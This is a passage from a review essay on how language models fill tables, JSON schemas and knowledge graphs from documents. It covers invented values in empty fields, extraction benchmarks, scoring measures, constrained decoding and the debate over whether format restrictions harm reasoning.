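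Those 12 uses show that the models could produce the phrase. Usman argues that they avoided it where using it would have meant giving up an answer. The counts don't establish that, since controversy may be harder to guess from a number of likes.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) studied a similar choice in tool calling, where a model picks a program to handle a request. Lee took 200 requests that one of ten tools could handle, and paired each with a version in which that tool was missing, so the correct answer was "None". The models answered either freely or under a constraint that allowed only the ten listed names and "None". The table shows how the constraint changed accuracy, in percentage points.

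| Model | Language of request | Correct "None" | Correct tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The constraint made the models more likely to name a tool. This raised accuracy by an average of 30 points on requests that had a suitable tool, and usually lowered it on requests that didn't, by an average of 15 points. At those rates, the constraint would lower overall accuracy only if more than about two-thirds of requests had no suitable tool. A table in which most cells are empty could have the same problem, though the models tested were very small and were doing a different task.

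Lee also separated two effects of constrained decoding, which limits the words the model can use and ends the answer early. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the score on "None" answers by 20 points, and adding the list of allowed names raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the results with and without constrained decoding would have shown almost no change. The list mostly repaired the format, since 545 of the 698 "None" answers it corrected had previously contained no readable answer.

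In an exploratory analysis in the same paper, the penalty stayed flat until the decoder was blocking about 48% of the model's probability, then rose steeply. This pattern is consistent with the arithmetic of blocked tokens.

Ferguson and colleagues suggest that constrained decoding may hurt complex extractions because a model that has trouble with a field can no longer skip it or write null. This depends on the schema, since a decoder allows null wherever the schema does. Usman and Lee's experiments show that allowing null may not be enough to stop a model from inventing a value.

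### The wording of a field

A field name also influences the value that follows it, because in JSON the name comes immediately before the value and is part of the text that the model continues. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested this by renaming one field and leaving the rest of the structure unchanged. The test compared the short name "steps" with a long name containing an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show the reasoning.

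On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the long name raised Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. Five of the seven models improved and two got worse. Most effects on a harder maths test were too small to distinguish from chance. Llama-3.2-3B's drop disappeared when the prompt also used the long name, and its score rose to 68.5%. For that model at least, a mismatch between the prompt and the enforced schema may have caused the drop.

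These were maths problems with known answers, so they don't show whether wording affects fabrication. It would be easy to test whether a field called "bonds, or null if none mentioned" gets more nulls than one called "bonds". The result might well differ between models, as it did with the maths problems.

There is better evidence that the wording of the prompt changes how models use an escape value such as "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano extract facts from hospital discharge summaries. Each of 17 fields could be "yes", "no" or "not documented", and three prompts described the same schema in different words. The typical agreement between prompts was 0.68 for one model and 0.69 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

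Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The models mostly agreed on whether the summary reported a condition, but not on whether it ruled the condition out or never mentioned it. The same confusion in the debt table would turn "the report doesn't mention bonds" into "the company has no bonds". Better wording can help, since disagreements in the targeted fields fell from 547 to 75 after Murin had a model revise one of the prompts. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so some of the answers that now match may be wrong.

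### From short posts to long documents

PhantomFill used short posts and tickets, in which missing evidence was easy to notice. Confirming that bonds are absent from a 200-page report requires checking all of it, so a model may be more likely to fill the cell with a plausible value. But most cells in a real table have a value, and a model may be more likely to leave one of them empty than to return an empty form. PhantomFill's percentages are therefore not estimates of how often a model would invent figures when filling a table from company reports.

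Chunking gives the model more chances to invent a value, because a fact in one chunk is missing from all the others. Alder's report would make about 20 chunks of the size SLIDERS uses. If the model had an independent 2% chance of inventing a bond in each chunk that doesn't mention one, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Reconciliation might not remove the invented bond, because SLIDERS merges partial records and could treat one figure among 19 nulls as the missing value.

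The relevance gate in SLIDERS is meant to reduce this risk by skipping chunks with nothing relevant in them. If the gate removed 11 of Alder's 20 chunks, the chance of an invented bond would fall to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

Joshi and colleagues tested the gate on 20 questions that SLIDERS had answered incorrectly. The gate had rejected 282 of 516 chunks, only one of them wrongly, so it seems to cause very few omissions, even in a sample chosen from the system's failures. The test doesn't measure how many invented values the gate prevented. The gate also works on whole chunks, not individual fields, so the page with Alder's bank loans would correctly pass, and the model would still have to leave the bonds cell empty.

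The closest test on long documents is *LegalHalluLens* by Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026). Four models read 510 complete commercial contracts and reported in JSON which of 41 clause types each contract contained. The models could mark any clause type as not present.

| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses reported as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.4% | 10.8% |
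| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7% | 18.0% |

These rates are far below PhantomFill's. The two open models, which are larger than any that Usman tested, used the escape value most of the time. But the published accuracy figures imply that about 28 of the 41 clause types are absent from an average contract, so Gemini 3 Flash would report about five clauses that aren't there and miss fewer than one that is. Llama would make about two errors of each kind. Some of the false reports may be real passages under the wrong heading. The study also had no prose answers for comparison, so it can't show how much the format contributed to the errors.

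Small models do much worse. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters found at least 93% of the values in regulatory documents, but only 15–43% of the values they returned were correct. They tended to return a value whether or not the document contained one. Every model in the study, including the larger ones, scored zero on two fields for annual river flow that were consistently missing from the documents.

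Some models overuse the escape value instead. In *ContractEval* (2025), Qwen3 8B without step-by-step reasoning answered "no related clause" for more than 30% of the clauses that were in the contracts. Gemma 3 4B never made this mistake, but a model that never used the escape value would also get a perfect score on this measure. Tests need to include both values that are in the document and values that are not.

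*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models and images of 200 handwritten prescriptions. GPT-5.6 left 93% of absent fields blank, Muse Spark 1.2 left 91%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83% and Claude Opus 5 79%. Gemini and Claude, which invented more, also attempted more of the hard-to-read fields, so there is some trade-off between inventing and omitting, but it is uneven. Compared with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 filled 1,483 fewer absent fields and skipped only 198 more fields that had a value.

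### Is the schema at fault?

Advocates of extraction can reply that a required field with no escape value is badly designed. SLIDERS requires null when no text supports a value, and GPT-5.5's fabrication rate in PhantomFill fell from 100% to zero once the schema had an escape value. A second benchmark called *ExtractBench*, from the extraction company LlamaIndex, also supports this reply. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) require null for anything a document leaves unanswered, and describe inventing a value for a blank field as the typical failure on dense forms. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent, scored 95.4% on those documents, so invented values and all other errors together lowered its score by less than 5 points.

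The reply is convincing for models that use the escape value, but much weaker for the eight open models that fabricated in at least 92% of trials even when they had an escape value, and for Sonnet, which did so in 90%. This matters for LiteCoST because its extractors have only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and untrained models of that size never used the escape value in PhantomFill. LiteCoST's models have extra training, but they may also enter related values labelled as inferred, and nobody has tested how often they do this when the source doesn't give the value.

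Training can improve how models handle missing evidence. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about products in shopping livestreams. Each JSON answer had fields for the chosen option, the state of the evidence and whether to abstain. The model that was best at choosing the right option did so 86.8% of the time, but it described the state of the evidence correctly in only 38.5% of cases. The gap is partly due to strict labels, because a model could choose the right option and still be marked wrong on the evidence for not noting that an unneeded source was missing.

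Shan and colleagues then trained four models on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence. The training gave extra reward when a model got a field right for both inputs, for example by answering when the evidence was there and abstaining when it wasn't. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, this training reduced invented values and other unsupported entries without making the models refuse more answerable questions overall.

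Another remedy is to check each value after extraction. Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of Gemma 4 26B challenge and defend each extracted clause. A new clause was added to the record only if a separate search of the contract confirmed it and the copies ended up agreeing. On 120 contracts, this cut false reports of absent clauses by 45%. The method takes many more model calls than a single extraction, which offsets some of the savings from using a small model.

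A good score on an extraction benchmark doesn't show that a model will leave a field empty when the document gives no value for it. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SO-Bench* that their main measures mostly reflect how many of the expected values a model found, so a model could add many unsupported fields and still score well. Usman recommends measuring how often a model uses the escape value before relying on it. For company reports, an analyst could include some reports known to have no bonds and count how many of their bond cells come back null.

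## Omitted and wrong values in extracted tables and graphs

A table can also be wrong when the source does contain the answer. A null in the bonds column is correct for Alder Foods, but it would be an omission for Cedar Freight, whose bond is in a note. In recent tests, most models nearly always produced the required fields, but the values were much less reliable. The exact difference is hard to measure because strict scoring also counts harmless differences in wording as errors.

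### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on short extraction tasks. Each task has a question, a schema and a text that contains the answer.

| Source | Tasks | Average length (tokens) | Best value accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 919 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| PDF pages, some of them scans | 209 | 527 | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B |
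| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 7,373 | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Singh and colleagues gave the models everything as text. They converted the PDF pages beforehand and used meeting transcripts made by people, so the scores don't include mistakes in reading images or recognising speech.

The main measure is strict:

value accuracy = (expected values that the output matches exactly, in the same position) / (all expected values)

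In one worked example, the reference record gives a film director's name, his nationality and whether he is alive. A model that writes "United States" instead of "American" matches two of the three values and scores 0.67.

Format errors were rare on the Wikipedia passages. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of its answers and included 99.6% of the expected fields, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. A field can count as included even if the model writes null in it, so a complete set of fields doesn't rule out omissions. Enforcing the schema with constrained decoding made little difference to value accuracy, which changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models that Singh and colleagues tested this way on the meetings.

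The PDF pages were shorter than the Wikipedia passages but had lower scores, so length alone doesn't explain the differences between sources. The PDF pages also had more complex schemas. About 61% of the schemas for Wikipedia passages contained lists of records or deep nesting, compared with 88% for PDF pages and 98% for meetings. Even the meeting transcripts are only about twice as long as a SLIDERS chunk, so this benchmark is closer to extraction from a single chunk than from a 200-page report.

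### How many of the errors are real?

Some of the mismatches are clearly errors. For example, participants in one meeting discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". Others are harmless, such as "First of December" for "December 1st", or a book's ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". Singh and colleagues print examples of both but don't count them separately. Their statement that 17–31% of the values extracted from Wikipedia passages are incorrect is too strong, because some of those values are correct but worded differently.

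Wording probably affects scores on the meetings most, since many of their fields hold descriptions. One reference answer gives a participant's task as "Write baseline for prototype", so a model that wrote "Write a baseline for the prototype" would get no credit.

A more lenient measure in the same benchmark gives partial credit for shared words. Its best scores are 88.7% for Wikipedia passages, 83.7% for PDF pages and 46.4% for meetings. But this measure can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. By the benchmark's formula, the wrong answer "25 to 35" scores 0.57 when the reference answer is "15 to 35 years", while the correct answer "First of December" scores only 0.40 when the reference answer is "December 1st".

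The order of a list also affects the score. If the reference lists Alder, Birch and Cedar, and a model leaves out Alder but gets the other two right, Birch moves into Alder's position and Cedar into Birch's. No item then matches the reference, so one omission makes the whole list count as wrong.

Records that break the schema score zero, which affects the rankings. On PDF pages, 99.5% of Gemma 4 31B's records were valid, compared with 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dividing value accuracy by those shares gives an accuracy within valid records of about 68% for Gemma and 71% for Gemini. Gemma's lead therefore comes from following the schema more often.

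Singh and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and set it to the minimum for GPT-5, because they argue that extraction is mostly looking things up. With these settings, GPT-5 scored 79.5% on Wikipedia passages, slightly below the 79.8% of Phi-4, a model with only 14 billion parameters. They conclude that a model's size doesn't predict its accuracy at extraction, but the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 extracts values when it can reason first.

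The benchmark has two conflicts of interest. It comes from the company JigsawStack, which entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta. That model came fifth on Wikipedia passages, with 82.1%, and sixth overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest score on meetings, also wrote first drafts of reference answers, which people then accepted or edited. A measure that rewards identical wording could favour it for that reason.

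### Building a table from several long documents

The AOE benchmark, from Zhong and colleagues' *Beyond Isolated Dots*, is closer to the task of comparing three annual reports. A model receives several complete documents and a question, chooses the columns for a table, and fills it in. The benchmark has 11 tasks and 373 tables. Seven tasks use company reports, either to follow one company over several years or to compare companies in the same industry. Two use Chinese court cases, for example to list each defendant's charge, sentence and fine. The other two use research papers, to find which papers cite each other or what results they report.

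| Documents | Average number per table | Average total length (tokens) | Best cell F1 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 4.2 | 1.8 million | 26.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Court cases and statutes | 9.6 | 64,000 | 42.1 | Doubao 1.5 Pro |
| Research papers | 3.5 | 250,000 | 20.8 | Doubao 1.5 Pro |

These are the best results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025 that worked from the documents without retrieval. All three came from models prompted to reason step by step. Newer models would probably do much better, but the gap between formatting a table correctly and filling it in correctly was already extreme. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B produced tables that a program could parse for 97% of the financial questions, but its cell F1 was 0.7.

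Models may have scored low on company reports because they couldn't see all of the text, rather than because they misread it. The average input was 1.8 million tokens, more than any of the nine models could take at once. Retrieval, which should help with inputs this long, lowered cell F1 in 14 of 18 comparisons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which rose from 14.8 to 34.4 on company reports, the highest score in that domain.

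Many cells also require calculation or judgement, not just copying. The financial tables include growth rates and ratios, so one misread revenue figure can make the revenue cell and the growth rates for that year and the next wrong. One legal task requires judging which laws apply to a case.

The scoring may also partly explain why Gemini's cell F1 was only 1.6 without the step-by-step prompt and 26.4 with it. The scoring identifies the rows of a financial table by file name, so a table that labels its rows by company could lose credit for correct figures, even though a language model tries to match labels that differ.

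Zhong and colleagues describe both omissions and inaccuracies but don't report how common each is, and cell F1 can't separate them. It combines precision *P* (correct cells as a share of those produced) with recall *R* (as a share of those required):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a table needs six cells. A model that fills in three and gets them all right has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that fills in all six and gets four right also has an F1 of 0.67. An analyst would see the gaps in the first table but not the two wrong figures in the second.

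### A digit that may not have been lost

The StructRAG paper gives an example of a number that changed when the system put it into a table. Li and colleagues wanted to explain why their system sometimes had a higher average score than other methods but fewer perfect answers. On the shortest spotlight questions, for instance, StructRAG averaged 74.5 and direct reading averaged 68.5, but only 47% of StructRAG's answers were perfect, compared with 55% for direct reading.

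They say this happens because converting text into a structure can alter the original wording. In their example, a report's depreciation of "$ 1,308,463" became "138463" in the table. The missing zero makes the table's figure about a tenth of the true amount, but a schema that asks for a number would accept either value.

However, the table printed in the same paper shows 1308463, with every digit in place. If the printed table is right, the system removed only the dollar sign and the commas, and Li and colleagues dropped the zero when they described it, so this is weak evidence that the model corrupted a value. The broken figure "4,483,1" in the LiteCoST table is a clearer example. A program that compared the digits in the table with those in the source would find either mistake, provided the table recorded where the value came from.

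### What a triple leaves out

Graphs lose information in other ways. A triple has room for two things and one relationship between them, while many facts also have a date, an amount or a condition. Suppose Cedar's note says that the company issued €145 million of bonds in March 2025, and that its parent company guarantees them until Cedar's credit rating improves. A model might extract these triples:

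- (Cedar Freight, issued, 2031 bond)
- (2031 bond, has value, €145 million)
- (parent company, guarantees, 2031 bond)

Because the date is missing, the guarantee looks permanent. If Cedar buys back €45 million of the bonds a year later, the next report adds (2031 bond, has value, €100 million). The graph then has two values for the same bond and doesn't show which is current.

Graphs can hold such details. The model could create a separate item for each event, such as "bond issue, March 2025", and link the date, amount and guarantee to it. But someone has to decide in advance that these details matter, just as someone has to choose a table's columns.

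GraphRAG, a widely used system from 2024, extracts triples from documents, builds them into a layered graph and retrieves from that graph to answer questions. Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary RAG on Loong, using Qwen2-72B for both. The results differed sharply between questions about a single fact and questions that follow a chain of connections:

| Input length (tokens) | Single fact, RAG | Single fact, GraphRAG | Chain, RAG | Chain, GraphRAG |
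|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 51.1 | 31.7 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 66.3 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 73.7 | 15.8 | 37.7 | 43.3 |
| 200,000–250,000 | 52.2 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 33.7 |

GraphRAG matched or beat RAG on chains, the kind of task graphs are designed for. On single facts, it scored far below RAG at every length and never gave a perfect answer. We would expect this pattern if extraction omitted or changed many specific figures. However, the GraphRAG scores may rest on very few questions. In the shortest band, it scored 54.29 on chains with 43% perfect answers, and a sample of seven could produce both figures.

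GraphRAG did better with a newer model. In tests by Joshi and colleagues with GPT-4.1, it scored 75.3 on FinanceBench, compared with 62.7 for ordinary RAG and 82.0 for direct reading. The three methods ranked in the same order on Loong and Oolong. But LongRAG, which retrieves longer passages and builds no graph, came within about three points of GraphRAG on FinanceBench and Loong and tied with it on Oolong. Retrieving longer passages would therefore give most of the benefit at a lower cost. Building the graph for 100 Wikipedia articles took 2.3 hours and cost $182.

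A more direct test would measure coverage, the share of correct answers that appear anywhere in the finished graph. If only 70 of 100 answers are in the graph, a system that relies on the graph alone can't get more than 70 right, except by guessing. Final scores like the ones above also reflect later mistakes in retrieval and reasoning, so they don't measure how many answers the extraction step lost.

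### One fact in several rows

Extraction can also produce too many rows, because a system that reads in chunks makes a new row each time a report repeats a fact. SLIDERS extracted 685 rows from the 100 company filings in the FinQ100 test, while the reference table has 105.

The answer could be wrong even if every one of those rows is accurate. If Birch's bank loans of €438.5 million appear in two rows, a query that adds up each company's debts gives Birch €877 million and puts it ahead of Cedar. Duplicates wouldn't affect a search for the largest single loan. Other stray rows can cause worse errors. Joshi and colleagues built the FinQ100 database using a question about which company has the lowest long-term borrowing. A row that gives a single loan instead of a company's total could be the lowest figure in the table and decide the answer.

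The rows in FinQ100 fell into 128 groups, averaging more than five rows each. Reconciliation reduced the average to nearly one row per group, which would leave around 128 rows, still about 20 more than the reference table. Without reconciliation, the score dropped by 19 points, or about five of the test's 25 questions. On the three benchmarks with shorter inputs, where tables averaged only about ten rows before reconciliation, removing it lowered scores by about two points.

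In the company filings, SLIDERS mostly had to choose between conflicting values, which is riskier than removing duplicates because a wrong choice deletes the right value. The Wikipedia articles about celebrities agreed with one another more often, but each gave only part of the information in any one place, so SLIDERS mainly had to remove duplicates and merge partial records. About half of the groups in the Wikipedia articles needed more than one round of changes. Matching different names for the same thing accounted for about 40% of the system's total cost.

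Extracting individual facts seems to be a smaller problem for SLIDERS than combining them. Joshi and colleagues report that 99% of the 410 facts they verified were correct. They checked only facts already in the table, so this figure accounts for wrong values but not for facts the model never extracted.

### Reading a structure back

A model can still answer incorrectly from a table or graph that has no errors. This risk seems to grow with the structure's size. When Li and colleagues removed StructRAG's question-splitting step and gave the model the whole structure at once, the score fell by about 1 point in each of Loong's two shortest document-length bands, 5 points in the next and 16 in the longest.

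Part of the difficulty may be that language models read text in sequence, so a system first has to linearise a table or graph, or write it out as a line of text. Cedar's cell under "Bonds" becomes something like "Cedar Freight, bonds, 145", and the model has to work out from the words alone how it relates to the other cells.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked inside models for the causes of such errors. Most of their analysis used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They gave it 5,000 questions about films, each with up to 20 triples (such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001") that included the answer. Any wrong answer therefore meant that the model had failed to use the evidence, not to find it.

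They measured two things while the model wrote its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Their first measure, structural shortcut reliance, is the attention on the triples that lead directly from the question to the answer, minus the attention on the rest:

SSR = average of (attention on the direct path − attention on everything else)

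The semantic alignment score (SAS) compares the model's internal representation of each answer token with its representations of the supporting triples. It scores each token by its similarity to the closest match, from −1 to 1, and averages these scores. A low average suggests that the model is relying on what it learned in training instead of the evidence.

Li, Han and colleagues then split the answers into four groups by whether each measure was high or low. They repeated the analysis on film questions that need two steps and on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. The last three columns show the share of wrong answers.

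| SSR | SAS | One-step questions | Two-step questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

They conclude that alignment with the evidence more consistently indicates a reliable answer. In every column, the group with the lowest error rate had high alignment, and the group with the highest had low alignment. But on two-step questions, attention, measured by SSR, made a bigger difference than alignment. Answers with high SSR were wrong 36% or 54% of the time, depending on alignment, compared with 15% or 18% for those with low SSR. On tables, the model failed so often that neither measure made much difference.

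The relationship is also weak for individual answers. On one-step questions, the correlation with whether an answer was right was 0.15 for SAS and −0.05 for SSR. The study didn't test whether changing the model's attention or representations improved its answers, so it can't establish that either one causes the errors. It also labels any answer, even a simple miscount, a "hallucination" if it shares too few words with the reference.

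Training a classifier on both measures worked better. It caught about half of Llama-2-7B's wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong. It outperformed methods based on the model's confidence or on text similarity. As described, though, the method can't check a new answer, because it uses the correct answer to decide which triples form the direct path.

Much stronger models also make mistakes at this stage, and these mistakes accounted for more than half of SLIDERS's wrong answers on BrowseComp+. Even when a database does the arithmetic, the model has to understand the columns well enough to write the right query.

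## Format errors and the effect of formatting on reasoning

One stray comma can make a strict parser reject a model's entire output, including the correct values. Developers can prevent most of these format errors by restricting what the model can write. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this restriction, or even just asking for a format, makes models reason worse.

### How constrained decoding works

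At each step, constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the format and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out how this changes the probability of a complete answer *Y*. If *p*(*Y*) is its probability without the constraint, and each *Z* is the total probability of the tokens that the schema allows at one step, then

*q*(*Y*) = *p*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ) if *Y* fits the schema, and 0 otherwise

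Suppose a debt-type field accepts only "bond" or "bank loan", and the model is filling it in for Cedar's bond, which a bank arranged. For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "bond" and 0.6 to "bank". After "bank", it assigns 0.9 to "-arranged", which would lead to "bank-arranged bond", and 0.1 to "loan".

| Output | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| "bond" (correct) | 40% | 40% |
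| "bank loan" (wrong value) | 6% | 60% |
| "bank-arranged bond" (format error) | 54% | 0% |

The decoder allows both first tokens, because either could begin a valid value. Once the model has written "bank", the only valid next token is "loan", and the decoder doesn't account for how unlikely that ending was. If it had sampled from complete valid answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would have chosen "bond" 87% of the time (0.4/0.46). *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that such exact sampling is impractical, so researchers use approximations.

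Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. At each step, constrained decoding divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their sum, *Z*. Because *Z* is never larger than 1, this division never lowers the probability of a valid answer.

The example meets these conditions, and "bond" stays at 40%. But a program would now accept wrong values in place of the 54% of outputs it would have rejected. Constrained decoding can therefore leave accuracy unchanged while making errors harder to notice, which is what critics of intermediate structures fear.

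Constrained decoding guarantees only that a finished output will fit the schema. The output can still contain a wrong number, such as 130 instead of 310, or a list with half its rows missing. The model may also fail to finish the output. On school maths problems, one small model that Nguyen and colleagues tested produced unparseable JSON about 12% of the time even under constrained decoding, probably because it reached its token limit first.

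### Valid output in ExtractBench

Ferguson and colleagues measured how often models produce valid output without constrained decoding. Their February 2026 benchmark has 35 PDF files with 2,076 pages and 12,867 values to extract. They gave each file and its schema to six models that newer versions have since replaced: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid.

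| Documents | Average pages | Fields in schema | Average output (tokens) | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 3,400 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 900 | 40 of 60 |
| Résumés | 3 | 31 | 3,200 | 26 of 42 |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,400 | 14 of 36 |
| Quarterly financial reports | 60 | 369 | 24,400 | 0 of 42 |

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output volume predicts failure better than document length. The credit agreements were the longest documents but needed the shortest answers, and the four models that could accept the files produced valid output every time. The research papers had a small schema, but their long reference lists made the output much larger.

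The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only five schemas. The paper also gives two different sizes for the financial outputs, an average of 24,400 tokens in one table and about 2,900 in another. The larger figure is easier to believe because each report has about 1,300 values, and 2,900 tokens would allow little more than two tokens per value, with hardly any room for field names.

Many of the failures had little to do with extraction:

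| Cause of failure | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 |
| Comma before a closing bracket | 31 |
| PDF over the provider's page limit | 20 |
| Output cut off partway | 9 |
| Input over the context limit | 2 |

Page and context limits caused 22 failures, all with Claude models. Anthropic's service accepted PDFs of at most 100 pages and rejected all the credit agreements. These failures don't show whether Claude could have extracted the values. Of the other 188 outputs, 107 (57%) were valid.

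The extra commas are also a minor problem, since a more tolerant parser could remove them. Twenty of the 31 were in the financial reports, so they caused almost half of the 42 failures on the 369-field schema. The zero is therefore less serious than it looks, though the paper doesn't report how accurate the contents were. The empty responses, nearly half of which were also on the financial reports, are harder to interpret because they don't show what went wrong.

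Ferguson and colleagues report that 72.9% of fields passed when the output was valid. They warn that this figure comes from the easier documents, because the harder ones mostly failed to produce valid output. The figure also doesn't match the counts in their paper, which imply that 844 of the 1,874 fields in valid outputs passed, or 45%. They may have averaged the scores differently.

### When a structured mode rejects the schema

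Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, even though these modes use constrained decoding, which should prevent syntax errors.

Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid outputs in the first experiment. Each provider supports only part of the language for writing schemas and may reject a schema that is too large or complex. On the other documents, the number of valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168.

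Those totals combine large gains and large losses. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6% to 51% and GPT-5's rose from 0% to 32%, while both Claude models dropped to 0%. On credit agreements, GPT-5 fell from 87% to 70%. The experiment is good evidence that services had trouble with complex schemas in early 2026, but weaker evidence that constrained decoding itself damages extraction.

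Very small models can also fail by returning the schema instead of filling it in. *VAREX* (2026) reports that some models with fewer than 4 billion parameters broke the format on 2–3% of documents with flat schemas. The rate rose to 68–69% when the schema defined a type once and referred to it elsewhere. One model with 2 billion parameters reached 91.5% accuracy when it followed the format, so it could evidently extract the values. This is a reason to give small extractors flat schemas, although training like LiteCoST's might also solve the problem.

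### Larger outputs in newer tests

Later results confirm that models have difficulty writing long outputs in one call. In the July 2026 benchmark from the extraction company LlamaIndex, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's structured mode. The model scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages, mainly because it left out whole records. It scored 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows.

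Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, scored 87.8% on the same tables. It can write programs to go through the pages and assemble the output, so it doesn't have to produce every record in one response. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this advantage, because the agent also used a different model.

By November, LlamaIndex had left single-call extraction out of its tests because of context and output limits. The new benchmark, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested coding agents and commercial extraction services on 100 synthetic documents. In one group, the average document required about 5,500 values, four times as many as the financial reports that every model had failed on in February. Claude Opus 5.5 with coding tools reached an F1 of 97.5% on that group.

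Output length is therefore no longer a barrier if the system can build its output in pieces. Even the best system, also Opus 5.5, extracted only 61% of the documents without errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose documents that had caused trouble for pilot systems, so ordinary documents should be easier. LlamaIndex also sells one of the products in both comparisons.

### The 2024 dispute over format restrictions

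A model can produce error-free JSON and still reason worse than it would have in prose. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this possibility. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all now obsolete. The reasoning tasks were school maths, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects that people swap.

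Scores tended to fall as the format became stricter. JSON mode, which providers offered to ensure valid JSON, usually did worst. Having the model answer in prose and then convert the answer to the required format did almost as well as prose alone. On classification, however, JSON mode often matched or beat prose, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

Some of the losses had simple causes. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode wrote its answer before its reasoning every time, so the reasoning couldn't help. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on the maths problems when asked for JSON of any kind and 23% when given a particular schema. But the paper also lists a 60% parsing failure rate for Haiku's JSON on these problems, so format errors may explain much of the drop.

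Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, argued that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B with clearer prompts and found small advantages for structured output:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
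| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt also rescored one set of recorded answers to the last-letter task and got 35%, 57% or 61%, depending on how the scoring program found the answer in the text. Kurt works for .txt, which makes structured-generation software, but the objection to unequal prompts is sound.

The reply left the question open for other models. A blog post, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, reports that a Gemini model scored 97% on a swapped-objects task when answering in prose and 86% with constrained decoding. Structured output did about as well as prose when the comparison also included JSON that the model produced from instructions alone.

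### The Format Tax

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published a larger experiment that separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They define the format tax as a model's score in free text minus its score in the required format. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The required formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the reasoning tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

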